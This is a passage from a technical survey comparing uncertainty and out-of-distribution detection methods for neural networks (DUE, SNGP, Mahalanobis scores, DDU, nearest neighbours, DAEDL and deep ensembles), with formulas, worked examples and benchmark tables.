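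$$\mu(x) = \mathbf{k}_Z^\top K_{ZZ}^{-1}\mathbf{m}, \qquad v(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}_Z^\top K_{ZZ}^{-1}\mathbf{k}_Z + \mathbf{k}_Z^\top K_{ZZ}^{-1} S K_{ZZ}^{-1}\mathbf{k}_Z$$

where $\mathbf{k}_Z$ holds the kernel values between the input and the inducing points. The first term of the variance is the prior variance. The second subtracts what exact knowledge of the function at the inducing points would remove, and the third adds back the uncertainty about the function at those points. Far from all of them, $\mathbf{k}_Z$ is close to zero and only the prior variance remains.

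DUE gives each class its own GP with a learned constant prior mean. Far from the training data, the logits return to these constants, so the predicted class probabilities are close to uniform only if the constants are roughly equal, which they probably are when the classes are balanced.

Training maximizes the evidence lower bound (ELBO), a quantity that never exceeds the log marginal likelihood:

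$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(y_i \mid f(x_i))\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big[q(\mathbf{u})\,\Vert\,p(\mathbf{u})\big]$$

The vector $\mathbf{u}$ contains the values of the function $f$ at the inducing points, $q$ is the learned distribution and $p$ is the prior. The first term rewards predictions that fit the labels, averaged over the uncertainty in $f$. The second term penalizes $q$ for moving away from the prior, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

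Since the first term is a sum over examples, DUE can train on small batches. Inverting the matrices takes time proportional to $m^2N$ instead of $N^3$. One optimizer jointly adjusts the network's weights, the positions of the inducing points, the mean and covariance of their values, and the kernel's settings.

The starting values of the inducing points and length scale matter because kernel values near zero give the optimizer almost no signal. Van Amersfoort and colleagues pass 1,000 random training examples through the untrained feature extractor and apply k-means, a clustering algorithm, to the features. They use the $m$ cluster centres as the initial inducing points and the average distance between pairs of these feature vectors as the initial length scale $l$, which enters the kernel as $e^{-\lVert h-h'\rVert^2/(2l^2)}$.

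Two examples at the average distance therefore start with a kernel value of 0.61. Without this step the value could be negligible, such as $e^{-200}$ for an average distance of 20 and a length scale of 1. SNGP's kernel has a fixed length scale of 1, so the network has to adapt the size of its features to match.

Ten inducing points were enough for DUE on CIFAR-10. Using 50, 100 or 1,000 did not significantly change accuracy (between 95.4% and 95.6%) or NLL (between 0.180 and 0.187). Van Amersfoort and colleagues attribute this to the trained feature extractor grouping examples into clusters. With so few points, DUE is close to a centroid method. The main differences are that each class's score depends on the input's distances to all the points, and that the model keeps a mean and a variance for each score. The comparison covered only accuracy and NLL on ordinary test images, so it does not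 show whether more points would help with unfamiliar ones.

For classification, DUE draws 32 sets of logits, averages their softmax outputs and uses the entropy of the average as its uncertainty. For regression, it uses the predictive variance.

DUE builds on two earlier deep kernel methods that were harder to train. GPDNN reduced the features to 25 dimensions before the GP, which makes collapse more likely, and SV-DKL placed its inducing points on a grid and used batches of 5,000. Both had to be pretrained with an ordinary output layer. DUE puts its GP directly on the Wide ResNet's 640 features and trains from scratch.

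Van Amersfoort and colleagues also retrained the older methods with their own settings. With a spectrally normalized Wide ResNet as the feature extractor, SV-DKL separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN with an AUROC of 0.959. With VGG-19, which has no residual connections, the AUROC was 0.498, no better than guessing, even though accuracy was 93.6%. GPDNN's AUROC fell from 0.958 to 0.876 between the same two extractors. These results show that a GP layer can fail badly on unsuitable features, but they don't isolate the effect of the constraint, because the architecture changed along with it.

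DUE's regression test came from personalized medicine. The task was to predict how much a treatment would change the outcome of each of about 750 infants from the Infant Health and Development Program. DUE jointly predicts the outcomes with and without treatment and takes the variance of their difference, because errors in the two predictions may be correlated. For example, if each prediction has a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.9, the difference has a variance of only 0.2.

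The model then hands its most uncertain cases to an expert and makes predictions for the rest. When van Amersfoort and colleagues deferred 10% of cases at random, the root mean squared error was 0.91 for DUE and 1.14 for an ensemble of five TARNets, a standard network for this task. When they deferred the most uncertain 10%, the errors fell to 0.48 and 0.76. DUE was more accurate with random deferral and gained more from deferring by uncertainty. In a harder version with a shift between training and test data, they deferred half the cases. Deferring by uncertainty instead of at random reduced the error from 1.63 to 1.05 for DUE and from 1.74 to 1.19 for the ensemble, so the gains were closer.

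### Certainty that grows in the wrong places

Van Amersfoort and colleagues' main objection to SNGP is that its uncertainty disappears as the training set grows, even in regions without data. They showed this on a one-dimensional regression problem whose training inputs form two groups with a gap between them. They trained each model on 1,000 points and then on 1 million points from the same distribution. With 1,000 points, SNGP's uncertainty band was wide in the gap. With 1 million, it was as narrow there as over the data. DUE's band in the gap was about equally wide at both sizes. A deep ensemble did not return to any prior in the gap, but it did not become fully certain there either.

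An SNGP model has a fixed number of output weights, and its cosine waves extend across the whole feature space, so each weight affects predictions everywhere. Each training point adds to the precision of these shared weights, so data in one region reduce the uncertainty about predictions in another.

The same thing happens with a straight line, which has only two weights. Suppose the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The standard deviation of the fitted line's prediction at 10 is 0.10 with 1,000 points and 0.003 with 1 million. Such a small standard deviation is justified if the true function is a straight line. If the function bends somewhere between 1 and 10, the prediction is wrong despite its small standard deviation.

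For SNGP, let $C$ be the average contribution of one example to the precision matrix. After $N$ examples, the precision is about $\tau I + NC$. If the contributions cover every direction at least a little, so that the smallest eigenvalue $c$ of $C$ is above zero, then for any input at all

$$\text{var}(x) \le \frac{2\sigma^2}{\tau + Nc}$$

The bound shrinks towards zero as $N$ grows, no matter how far the input is from the data. This may take a lot of data, because $c$ can be tiny. If $c$ is 0.00001 and $\tau$ is 1, 1,000 examples add only 0.01 to the precision in the least covered direction, while 1 million add 10. The prior also constrains the mean less as $N$ grows, so the logits need not return to zero far from the data. An exact GP avoids this problem because it corresponds to infinitely many features, so a finite dataset always leaves some directions untouched. DUE avoids it because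 its variance depends on the distance to the inducing points, regardless of the number of examples.

The problem is probably milder in classifiers than in the demonstration. In regression with a noise variance of 1, each example's contribution to the precision is unscaled. A classifier multiplies each contribution by $\hat p(1-\hat p)$, so 1 million examples with a probability of 0.9999 add about as much as 100 regression examples. The 2020 version's moving average would also keep the precision from growing with the dataset. Van Amersfoort and colleagues computed SNGP's uncertainty with the exact sum and a prior precision of 1, so their result does not apply to that version.

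Liu and colleagues reply that they wanted a simple, practical baseline that makes a network distance aware with few changes to its training, rather than an approximation of the exact GP. In preliminary experiments they tried two more accurate approximations, better random features for the kernel and near-exact averaging over the logits, but neither brought a meaningful improvement. They accept that an exact posterior might still give better uncertainty estimates.

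That evidence doesn't fully answer the objection. A better set of 1,024 random features is still finite, so its uncertainty would shrink in the same way. The effect would be most likely to appear on ImageNet, the largest image dataset tested, but the main results there cover accuracy and calibration, not the detection of unfamiliar images.

Liu and colleagues also tested the weaknesses of inducing points on the same kind of one-dimensional problem, comparing their random-feature GP with an exact GP and an inducing-point GP. The exact GP's mean returned to zero in the gap and beyond the data, and the random-feature model followed it apart from the ripples. The inducing-point model predicted negative values there, and its predictions depended on where the inducing points were. Liu and colleagues don't claim that their approximation is better, and note that more modern inducing-point methods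 may fix the problem. In a model with a learned constant mean, like DUE, returning to a nonzero value would not be an error.

The two toy problems suggest that DUE may estimate uncertainty poorly for familiar inputs far from its few inducing points, and that SNGP may become overconfident when the dataset is very large. They don't settle which approximation suits a real classifier.

### Inducing points in 2026

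*Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) applies DUE's approach to regression problems with thousands of outputs, such as climate variables at many locations. The model gives each output a learned vector and feeds it, together with the input, into a residual, spectrally normalized network. The network maps the pair to a point in an embedding space, where an ordinary kernel compares it with a set of inducing points. Two outputs are strongly correlated when the network places them close together.

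Jiang and colleagues mention distance awareness, but unlike DUE, they use spectral normalization chiefly to stop the deep kernel from overfitting, the failure that Ober and colleagues described. They report that their model predicts better and needs less computation than other multi-output GPs on several problems, including a climate model with more than 10,000 outputs. These comparisons concern predictive accuracy among GP models, and their networks have about five layers of ten units, far smaller than those typically used for image classification.

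Jiang and colleagues also adopt a correction to the ELBO, which Titsias and Bui and colleagues proposed in 2025. For each training point, let $d_n$ be the part of the prior variance that the inducing points leave unexplained, and let $\sigma_y^2$ be the noise variance. With Gaussian noise, the standard objective subtracts a penalty that is proportional to $d_n$, and the corrected one subtracts a logarithm:

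$$\frac{d_n}{2\sigma_y^2} \quad\text{becomes}\quad \tfrac{1}{2}\log\Big(1 + \frac{d_n}{\sigma_y^2}\Big)$$

For an unexplained variance of 0.1 and a noise variance of 0.01, the penalty falls from 5 to 1.2. The new objective is a tighter bound on the marginal likelihood.

This could matter for feature collapse because a deep kernel can reduce $d_n$ by moving the features of training points towards the inducing points. The standard penalty therefore adds to the incentive to squeeze features together, and the logarithm weakens that incentive. This is an inference from the formula; Jiang and colleagues present the correction as a way to improve predictions. The closed form also requires Gaussian noise, so it would apply to DUE's regression models but not directly to its classifiers.

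## Density and distance in feature space: Mahalanobis scores, DDU and nearest neighbours

Unlike SNGP and DUE, density methods keep the softmax layer and add their uncertainty score only after training.

### The Mahalanobis score

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, proposed a score that works with any trained softmax classifier and needs no retraining. They compute the mean feature vector of each class and one covariance matrix for all classes together:

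$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} h(x_i), \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}(h(x_i)-\mu_c)(h(x_i)-\mu_c)^\top$$

The confidence score of a new input is then

$$M(x) = \max_c\; -(h(x)-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h(x)-\mu_c)$$

The Mahalanobis score is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance from an input's features to the nearest class mean. This distance measures a displacement relative to how much the training features vary in that direction. If the variance within a class is 4 along one axis and 0.25 along another, a displacement of 2 gives a squared distance of 1 along the first axis and 16 along the second. The squared Euclidean distance is 4 in both cases.

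The shared covariance matrix comes from a link with the softmax layer. Suppose that the features of every class follow a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance, and write $z$ for $h(x)$ and $\pi_c$ for the frequency of class $c$. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\log p(y=c\mid z) = \mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}z - \tfrac12\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c + \log\pi_c + (\text{terms equal for all classes})$$

which is a softmax classifier with linear logits. One of the terms that are equal for all classes is $-\tfrac12 z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z$, which falls without limit as $z$ moves outwards. It cancels in the softmax, so the class probabilities lose the part of the Gaussian model that depends most on distance. The Mahalanobis score keeps it.

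Lee and colleagues infer that the features of a softmax classifier might be Gaussian, because Gaussian features can produce softmax class probabilities. This doesn't prove that the features are Gaussian, since many other distributions lead to the same probabilities. They also found that assigning each test image to the nearest class by Mahalanobis distance was about as accurate as using the softmax layer. This result supports the positions of the class means but gives little evidence about the shape of the distribution far from them, which matters most for unfamiliar inputs.

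The plain score was not enough to beat the best detectors of 2018, so Lee and colleagues added two steps. One changes each input slightly in the direction that raises its score, $\hat x = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x M(x))$, which in their experiments widened the gap between familiar and unfamiliar images. The other computes the score at many layers and takes a weighted sum. With a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN as the unfamiliar set, they obtained:

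| Score | AUROC | SVHN images rejected when 95% of CIFAR-10 images pass |
|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 0.899 | 32% |
| ODIN | 0.967 | 87% |
| Mahalanobis, last features only | 0.939 | 55% |
| With input change | 0.983 | 92% |
| With all layers | 0.984 | 91% |
| With both | 0.991 | 96% |

ODIN, an earlier method, also changes the input and then rescales the logits. The plain Mahalanobis score performed clearly worse than ODIN but outperformed it with either extra step added.

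The input change requires a gradient with respect to the input and then another run of the network. The full algorithm repeats this for every layer, so the best version is no longer a single-pass method. The layer weights come from a small classifier that must be trained on examples of both accepted and rejected inputs, though Lee and colleagues report that tuning without real OOD data preserved performance.

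### DDU: one Gaussian per class on constrained features

Mukhoti and colleagues suspected that Lee and colleagues needed the extras because they had ignored the structure of the feature space. Scores from earlier layers often separated unfamiliar images from familiar ones better than scores from the last layer did. This fits the explanation, since less information may have been lost by the earlier layers. DDU therefore starts with a network built to resist feature collapse and drops the extras.

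DDU trains a residual network with spectral normalization, using the ordinary softmax layer and cross-entropy loss. Where a standard ResNet reduces the image size, its shortcut connection reads only one pixel in each 2×2 patch. Mukhoti and colleagues average all four instead. They also replace the ReLU in the residual blocks with a leaky version that multiplies negative values by 0.01 rather than setting them to zero.

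After training, one pass through the training set supplies a mean $\mu_c$, a covariance matrix $\Sigma_c$ and a frequency $\pi_c$ for each class. These define a mixture of Gaussians, and the feature density of a new input is

$$q(z) = \sum_c \pi_c\,\mathcal N(z;\,\mu_c,\Sigma_c)$$

This procedure is called Gaussian discriminant analysis (GDA). Low density indicates epistemic uncertainty. Softmax entropy measures aleatoric uncertainty, but only for inputs whose density is high enough. If an input could never occur, its true label probabilities are undefined, and so is its aleatoric uncertainty.

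Suppose that two classes have feature means $(-2,0)$ and $(2,0)$, equal frequencies and the identity matrix as covariance. If the softmax layer has learned the correct probabilities for these classes, four inputs score as follows:

| Input | Features | Log density | Softmax entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical of A | $(-1.8, 0.1)$ | −2.6 | 0.01 |
| Ambiguous | $(0, 0)$ | −3.8 | 1.00 |
| Far from both | $(0, 6)$ | −21.8 | 1.00 |
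| Far out on B's side | $(8, 0)$ | −20.5 | 0.00 |

The entropy is the same for the ambiguous input and the input far from both classes, and zero for the unfamiliar input on B's side. The density separates the two familiar inputs from the two unfamiliar ones. DUQ, by contrast, gave an ambiguous input and a distant one almost the same score.

Mukhoti and colleagues fit a separate covariance matrix for each class, whereas Lee and colleagues share one matrix across classes. The shared matrix did better only when SVHN was the unfamiliar dataset. With CIFAR-10 as the training set and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar dataset, the AUROC was 0.913 with separate matrices and 0.829 with a shared one. In their OOD tests, DDU beat DUQ and SNGP overall and often matched a deep ensemble.

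### Why softmax entropy is an unreliable warning

Mukhoti and colleagues also prove that a single network's entropy cannot consistently stand in for an ensemble's disagreement. An ensemble's predictive entropy is the sum of its mutual information, which measures that disagreement, and its members' mean entropy. If two inputs have the same predictive entropy, the one with the higher mutual information must therefore have the lower mean entropy, so at least one member gives it a lower entropy than the other input. Ranking by that member's entropy alone would make this input the more familiar of the two, although by the ensemble's mutual information it is the less familiar.

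This rarely shows on standard benchmarks because their images are mostly unambiguous. If aleatoric uncertainty is low everywhere, high predictive entropy must come from epistemic uncertainty, so it detects OOD inputs well. Mukhoti and colleagues use this to explain why earlier studies found predictive entropy better than mutual information at detecting OOD inputs.

### Why one Gaussian model cannot do both jobs

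The fitted Gaussians also imply class probabilities, so the softmax layer may look unnecessary. Mukhoti and colleagues argue that it is needed, because good class probabilities and a good density come from maximizing different quantities:

$$\log q(y, z) = \log q(y\mid z) + \log q(z)$$

A classifier is well calibrated when it maximizes the first term on the right, and a density model is best when it maximizes the second. GDA maximizes their sum. They show that a mixture with one component per class may be unable to maximize both terms. Any mixture that does maximize both must be the GDA solution, but the GDA solution need not maximize either.

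Mislabelled data can create a conflict between fitting the feature density and predicting the right class probabilities. Suppose the features are single numbers in two equally large clusters, centred at −5 and 5 with a standard deviation of 1. Each cluster belongs to one class, but 4% of the labels are wrong, so the correct probability of the main class at a cluster's centre is 0.96. GDA computes each class's mean and spread from its labelled examples, including the 4% in the wrong cluster, and gets means of −4.6 and 4.6 and a standard deviation of 2.2. At −5, it gives the main class a probability of 0.9999. Gaussians centred at −5 and 5 would need a standard deviation of about 4 to give a probability of about 0.96, but a standard deviation of 1 fits the density best.

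An early version of Mukhoti and colleagues' paper contains a similar test with three classes and 4% label noise. GDA assigned no aleatoric uncertainty to a point that the noise had made ambiguous.

DDU takes its probabilities from the softmax layer, which avoids the damage to them, but its density still comes from GDA and is still distorted. In the example, GDA's density at 0, where there are no data, is 23% of its density at −5, while the true ratio is below 0.001%. Mukhoti and colleagues acknowledge that a more complex density model might do better, but chose GDA because it is simple and needs no further training.

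### Too few examples for a covariance matrix

A class's covariance matrix for $n$ features has an inverse only if the class has more than $n$ examples. A Wide ResNet has 640 features, so CIFAR-10 has enough training images per class (5,000) but CIFAR-100 does not (500). *Igeood* (2022) notes that the matrix used for the Mahalanobis score also often lacks an inverse, so users substitute a pseudo-inverse.

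The pseudo-inverse can make a detector miss unfamiliar inputs. It gives no weight to directions in which the training features never vary, although a displacement in such a direction is a clear sign of unfamiliarity. Suppose the second of two features is always 0 in the training data and is 5 for a new input. With the pseudo-inverse, this feature adds nothing to the squared distance. With another common remedy, adding 0.01 to each variance before inverting, it adds $25/0.01 = 2{,}500$. The choice between these remedies can matter more than the Gaussian assumption.

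DDU's algorithm, as Mukhoti and colleagues describe it, has no step for this case. Their test on increasing fractions of Dirty-MNIST suggests that the problem occurs in practice, because the plotted log densities are so extreme that the axis is in units of $10^{14}$. Nearly singular covariance matrices are a likely cause, since the smallest fraction, 1%, has only about 1,200 images, or 120 per class, and the ResNet-18 has 512 features.

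### Choosing examples to label

Active learning is a practical test of whether a score isolates epistemic uncertainty. A researcher trains a model on a few labelled examples, gets labels for the unlabelled examples with the highest uncertainty, and repeats. Labels for ambiguous examples are largely wasted, so a good score should not rank an example highly just because it is ambiguous.

Mukhoti and colleagues started with 20 random MNIST digits and added five per round until they had 300. They ranked the pool by DDU's density, by the softmax entropy of one ResNet-18, or by the scores of an ensemble of three. The number of labels needed to reach 90% test accuracy was:

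| Score used to choose examples | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| Ensemble of 3, mutual information | 155 |
| DDU, feature density | 160 |
| Ensemble of 3, predictive entropy | 185 |
| One network, softmax entropy | 245 |

DDU came within one round of the best ensemble score while training one network per round instead of three. On CIFAR-10, where the number of labels grew from 1,000 to 20,000, DDU again clearly beat softmax entropy and was competitive with the ensemble.

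The Dirty-MNIST version made the choice much harder because its pool had 1,000 ordinary digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones. DDU reached 70% accuracy with 240 labels, while softmax entropy never got above about 50%. The ensemble's mutual information also did well. Its predictive entropy did worse than DDU, and the difference grew with the number of labels, since predictive entropy is also high for ambiguous digits. SNGP, DUQ and the feature density of a VGG-16 did much worse.

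Entropy does unusually badly on a pool where 98% of the images are ambiguous, so the size of the advantage won't carry over to cleaner data, as the CIFAR-10 result shows. It is also unclear why the density worked in the first rounds. With 20 labels there are about two examples per class, and a covariance matrix estimated from two points has only one direction with any variance. Even at 160 labels, each class has about 16 examples for 512 features. The score must have depended heavily on how the code made the matrices invertible, and it probably acted more as a distance to the labelled points than as a fitted density.

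Mukhoti and colleagues also applied DDU to semantic segmentation on Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs with labelled pixels. They checked that pixels of the same class had similar features across the image, then treated each pixel as a separate example and fitted one Gaussian per class regardless of position. In one photograph, the network mislabelled a large patch. The density was low over the whole patch, but the softmax entropy was high only along the edges of objects, where the label is ambiguous.

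### Near-OOD inputs and the relative Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis score works much better on far-OOD inputs than on near-OOD ones. Ren and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, proposed subtracting a second distance from it. They fit one more Gaussian to all the training features without regard to class, with mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$. The relative Mahalanobis distance to class $c$ is

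$$\text{RMD}_c(z) = \text{MD}_c(z) - \text{MD}_0(z)$$

where $\text{MD}_c$ is the squared distance to the class mean and $\text{MD}_0$ the squared distance to the overall mean, each using its own covariance matrix. The smallest value over all classes is the uncertainty score. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) describes the subtraction as removing the effect of the overall shape of the training data.

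An example with two features shows what the subtraction does. The two classes have means $(-4,0)$ and $(4,0)$ and variance 1 in each direction, so only the first feature distinguishes them. The overall Gaussian has variance 17 along the first feature and 1 along the second.

| Input | Features | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | $(4, 0)$ | 0 | −0.9 |
| Familiar, unusual in the second feature | $(4, 3)$ | 9.0 | −0.9 |
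| Near-OOD, between the classes | $(1.5, 0)$ | 6.3 | 6.1 |
| Far-OOD in the second feature | $(4, 20)$ | 400 | −0.9 |

The plain distance is larger for the familiar but unusual input than for the near-OOD one. The relative distance reverses this order because the variation in the second feature cancels out.

The last row shows that the relative distance gives the same score to a typical input and one that is 20 standard deviations away in the second feature. When all $C$ classes share a covariance matrix, the score depends on at most $C-1$ directions in feature space, the ones that distinguish the class means. For CIFAR-10 and a Wide ResNet, that is at most 9 directions out of 640, and the score ignores distance along the rest. This is reasonable if the unfamiliar inputs are new classes that resemble the known ones, and risky otherwise.

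Ren and colleagues tested the relative Mahalanobis distance on near-OOD tasks, which were distinguishing CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10 and detecting unfamiliar text-classifier requests and genomic sequences. It improved AUROC over the standard Mahalanobis distance, with the largest gain, 15 percentage points, on genomics. It was also less sensitive to hyperparameters.

*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) tested a ResNet-18 on OpenOOD, a collection of standard OOD benchmarks, and again found the plain Mahalanobis distance weak on near-OOD images. Adjusting the covariance matrix substantially improved the plain distance and also improved the relative distance, so the subtraction used in the relative distance had not removed the whole problem. In remarks on earlier work rather than results of its own, *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects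 that the relative distance's statistical assumptions often fail to generalize across datasets and that correlations are hard to estimate when there are many features.

### Nearest neighbours

One can also drop the Gaussian and measure distance to the training examples themselves. Sun and colleagues introduced the best-known score of this type in 2022. It scales every feature vector to length 1 and takes the distance from the new input to its $k$-th nearest training example:

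$$s_k(x) = \lVert \hat h(x) - \hat h(x_{(k)})\rVert, \qquad \hat h(x) = \frac{h(x)}{\lVert h(x)\rVert}$$

A larger distance means more uncertainty. Using the $k$-th neighbour instead of the nearest prevents a single odd training example from making nearby inputs seem less uncertain.

The nearest-neighbour distance makes no assumption about the shape of a class. Suppose a class consists of two equal-sized clusters, centred at −5 and 5 on a line, each with a standard deviation of 1. A single Gaussian fitted to the class has mean 0 and standard deviation 5.1, so its density is highest at 0, where there are no examples. The nearest-neighbour distance is large at 0. It also needs no covariance matrix, so it works when a class has few examples.

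The nearest-neighbour detector has to store the training set's features and search them for every prediction. Scaling each feature vector to length 1 also discards its original length, as the cosine similarities of LDU and DDAR do. Like the Mahalanobis and DDU scores, it can't detect inputs whose features have collapsed onto those of familiar inputs.

### From a ranking to softer probabilities

A Mahalanobis distance, a feature density and a nearest-neighbour distance all rank inputs by familiarity, but none of them changes the predicted probabilities. In the DDU example, the input at $(8,0)$ has a very low density, yet the softmax layer still gives class B a probability of practically 1, so a user who reads only the probability gets no warning. AUROC is unaffected by this problem because it depends only on the ranking. ECE and NLL depend on the probabilities, which for DDU are those of an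 ordinary softmax network. Temperature scaling can improve both metrics on familiar data, but it ignores the density.

The scores also have no common scale across networks. A log density of −500 may be typical for one network and extreme for another, so a user has to set a threshold from the training data and decide what to do with inputs below it. SNGP needs neither step, because its variance and shrinking logits change the predicted probabilities directly.

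Posterior Networks, which Charpentier and colleagues introduced in 2020, bring the density into the prediction. For each input they output a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over sets of class probabilities with one positive parameter $\alpha_c$ per class. Its mean gives class $c$ the probability $\alpha_c/\alpha_0$, where $\alpha_0$ is the sum of the parameters. A large $\alpha_0$ means that the distribution is concentrated around its mean. The parameters work like counts of evidence:

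$$\alpha_c = 1 + N_c\,q(z\mid c)$$

The density $q(z\mid c)$ comes from a normalizing flow, a trainable invertible network that turns a simple distribution into a complicated one. Suppose there are two classes with 5,000 examples each, and an input has a density of 0.01 under the first class and almost zero under the second. Its parameters are then 51 and 1, so the first class gets a probability of 0.98. Far from the data, both densities approach zero and both parameters approach 1, so each class gets a probability near 0.5.

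Yoon and Kim, in *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning*, object that Posterior Networks rely so heavily on the density that they may struggle where good features are hard to obtain. Their alternative, DAEDL, takes the density from GDA, as DDU does, and uses it to scale the logits. They first compute the log density of the new input and place it on a scale from 0 to 1, using the lowest and highest values in the training set:

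$$s(x) = \text{clip}\left(\frac{\log q(z) - d_{\min}}{d_{\max}-d_{\min}}\right), \qquad \alpha_c = \exp\big(s(x)\,f_c(x)\big)$$

Here $f_c$ is the logit of class $c$, and clipping replaces values below 0 by 0 and values above 1 by 1. The mean of this Dirichlet distribution is exactly a softmax of the logits multiplied by $s(x)$. DAEDL is therefore temperature scaling with a separate temperature, $1/s(x)$, for each input. With logits of 6, 0 and 0, the confidence depends on the density as follows:

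| $s(x)$ | Confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.995 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 0.48 |
| 0 | 0.33 |

Earlier evidential methods compute $\alpha_c$ as 1 plus a non-negative output of the network. On the two moons problem, Yoon and Kim found such a model uncertain only along the boundary between the classes, like an ordinary softmax network. The added 1 can also make predictions on familiar inputs less confident. With three classes and outputs of 1, 0 and 0, for example, the top class gets a probability of only 0.5. DAEDL removes this constant.

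One weakness of the formula is that its scale depends on the single least typical training example. If most training images have log densities between 600 and 1,000 but one has −3,000, an unfamiliar input at 0 gets $s(x) = 0.75$ and keeps most of its confidence. The sum $\alpha_0$, which DAEDL uses as its epistemic score, can also rank a familiar input as less familiar than one of zero density. With ten classes, an input of zero density always has $\alpha_0 = 10$, while a familiar input with a top logit of 2 and nine logits of −4 has $\alpha_0 = 7.6$, despite a confidence of 0.98. Training favours larger values of $\alpha_0$ for correct predictions, which should make this rare.

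Yoon and Kim compared DAEDL with other Dirichlet-based methods on CIFAR-10, using a VGG-16. They measured OOD detection by AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, which like AUROC depends only on the ranking. DAEDL scored 0.855 against SVHN and 0.882 against CIFAR-100, compared with 0.802 and 0.820 for Posterior Networks. It also had higher accuracy (91.1% vs. 84.9%) and a lower Brier score (0.143 vs. 0.228), though some of the improvement in the Brier score must come from the higher accuracy. In an ablation, most of the gain in uncertainty estimation came from the density, and most of the gain in accuracy came from replacing the constant with an exponential.

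Yoon and Kim's main comparisons include neither a deep ensemble nor DDU. The proof that DAEDL is distance aware with respect to its inputs assumes residual connections, which VGG-16 lacks. Yoon and Kim also tested whether confidence fell on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. At the strongest corruption level, DAEDL separated these from clean images slightly better than the largest softmax probability did (0.777 against 0.750), but this again measures only ranking. They measured the Brier score only on clean images, so these experiments don't show whether scaling the logits by density gives well-calibrated probabilities under distribution shift.

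## Performance against deep ensembles on shifted and unfamiliar data

SNGP, unlike DAEDL, has published results on calibration under distribution shift. Liu and colleagues compared it with deep ensembles of ten networks on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, using a Wide ResNet for the CIFAR datasets and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. They also included MC dropout, which averages the predictions from ten runs of one network, with a random selection of its units switched off in each run.

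### Corrupted images

The numbers are averages over ten training runs:

| Test set | Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | One softmax network | 79.0% | 0.153 | 1.042 |
| | SNGP | 79.3% | 0.099 | 0.745 |
| | MC dropout | 78.6% | 0.099 | 0.829 |
| | Deep ensemble | 80.4% | 0.092 | 0.768 |
| CIFAR-100-C | One softmax network | 55.0% | 0.258 | 2.663 |
| | SNGP | 55.3% | 0.060 | 1.919 |
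| | MC dropout | 54.6% | 0.136 | 2.198 |
| | Deep ensemble | 57.6% | 0.146 | 2.078 |
| ImageNet-C | One softmax network | 40.5% | 0.103 | 3.21 |
| | SNGP | 41.1% | 0.045 | 3.03 |
| | MC dropout | 42.4% | 0.046 | 2.96 |
| | Deep ensemble | 44.9% | 0.047 | 2.82 |

The ensemble was the most accurate method on all three test sets, making 5% to 7% fewer errors than SNGP. SNGP is not designed to improve accuracy, and its accuracy was within 0.6 percentage points of the ordinary network's.

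SNGP and the ensemble were much closer in calibration. On ImageNet-C, SNGP's ECE was 0.002 lower than the ensemble's, but it varied between runs by 0.012, so the lead is too small to show a difference. The ensemble was slightly better calibrated on CIFAR-10-C, and SNGP was clearly better calibrated only on CIFAR-100-C. If all the miscalibration on CIFAR-100-C is overconfidence, as is usual under corruption, average confidence equals accuracy plus ECE. On that assumption, the ordinary network had an average confidence of 81% and an accuracy of 55%, compared with 72% and 58% for the ensemble and 61% and 55% for SNGP.

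NLL also measures how well predictions separate likely labels from unlikely ones. On ImageNet-C, the ensemble and SNGP had the same ECE, but the ensemble had the lower NLL, so its predictions were more informative. On the corrupted CIFAR sets, SNGP had the lower NLL even though it made more errors, presumably because it made fewer errors with extreme confidence. On clean images, however, the ensemble had the lowest NLL of these four methods on all three datasets.

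### Calibrating the baselines

SNGP's kernel amplitude complicates the comparison because Liu and colleagues tuned it on held-out images, much as one tunes a temperature. They chose 20 for CIFAR-10, 7.5 for CIFAR-100 and 1 for ImageNet. In describing the baselines and training settings, they mention no comparable tuning for the ordinary network or the ensemble. If the baselines were not tuned, SNGP received an adjustment that could also have been made to any softmax network.

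Mukhoti and colleagues provide a partial check. They trained the same Wide ResNet on the same data, reached similar accuracy, and reported ECE after temperature scaling. The table sets their results on clean images beside those from the SNGP study:

| Method | CIFAR-10, SNGP study | CIFAR-10, DDU study, scaled | CIFAR-100, SNGP study | CIFAR-100, DDU study, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One softmax network | 0.028 | 0.009 | 0.107 | 0.046 |
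| SNGP | 0.017 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.043 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.011 | 0.008 | 0.041 | 0.033 |

After temperature scaling, the ordinary network had half of SNGP's expected calibration error (ECE) on CIFAR-10 and nearly the same ECE on CIFAR-100. The SNGP study used ten-member ensembles and the DDU study used five-member ones, and the two groups used different code. Even so, fitting a single temperature seems to give an ordinary network most of SNGP's calibration advantage on clean images.

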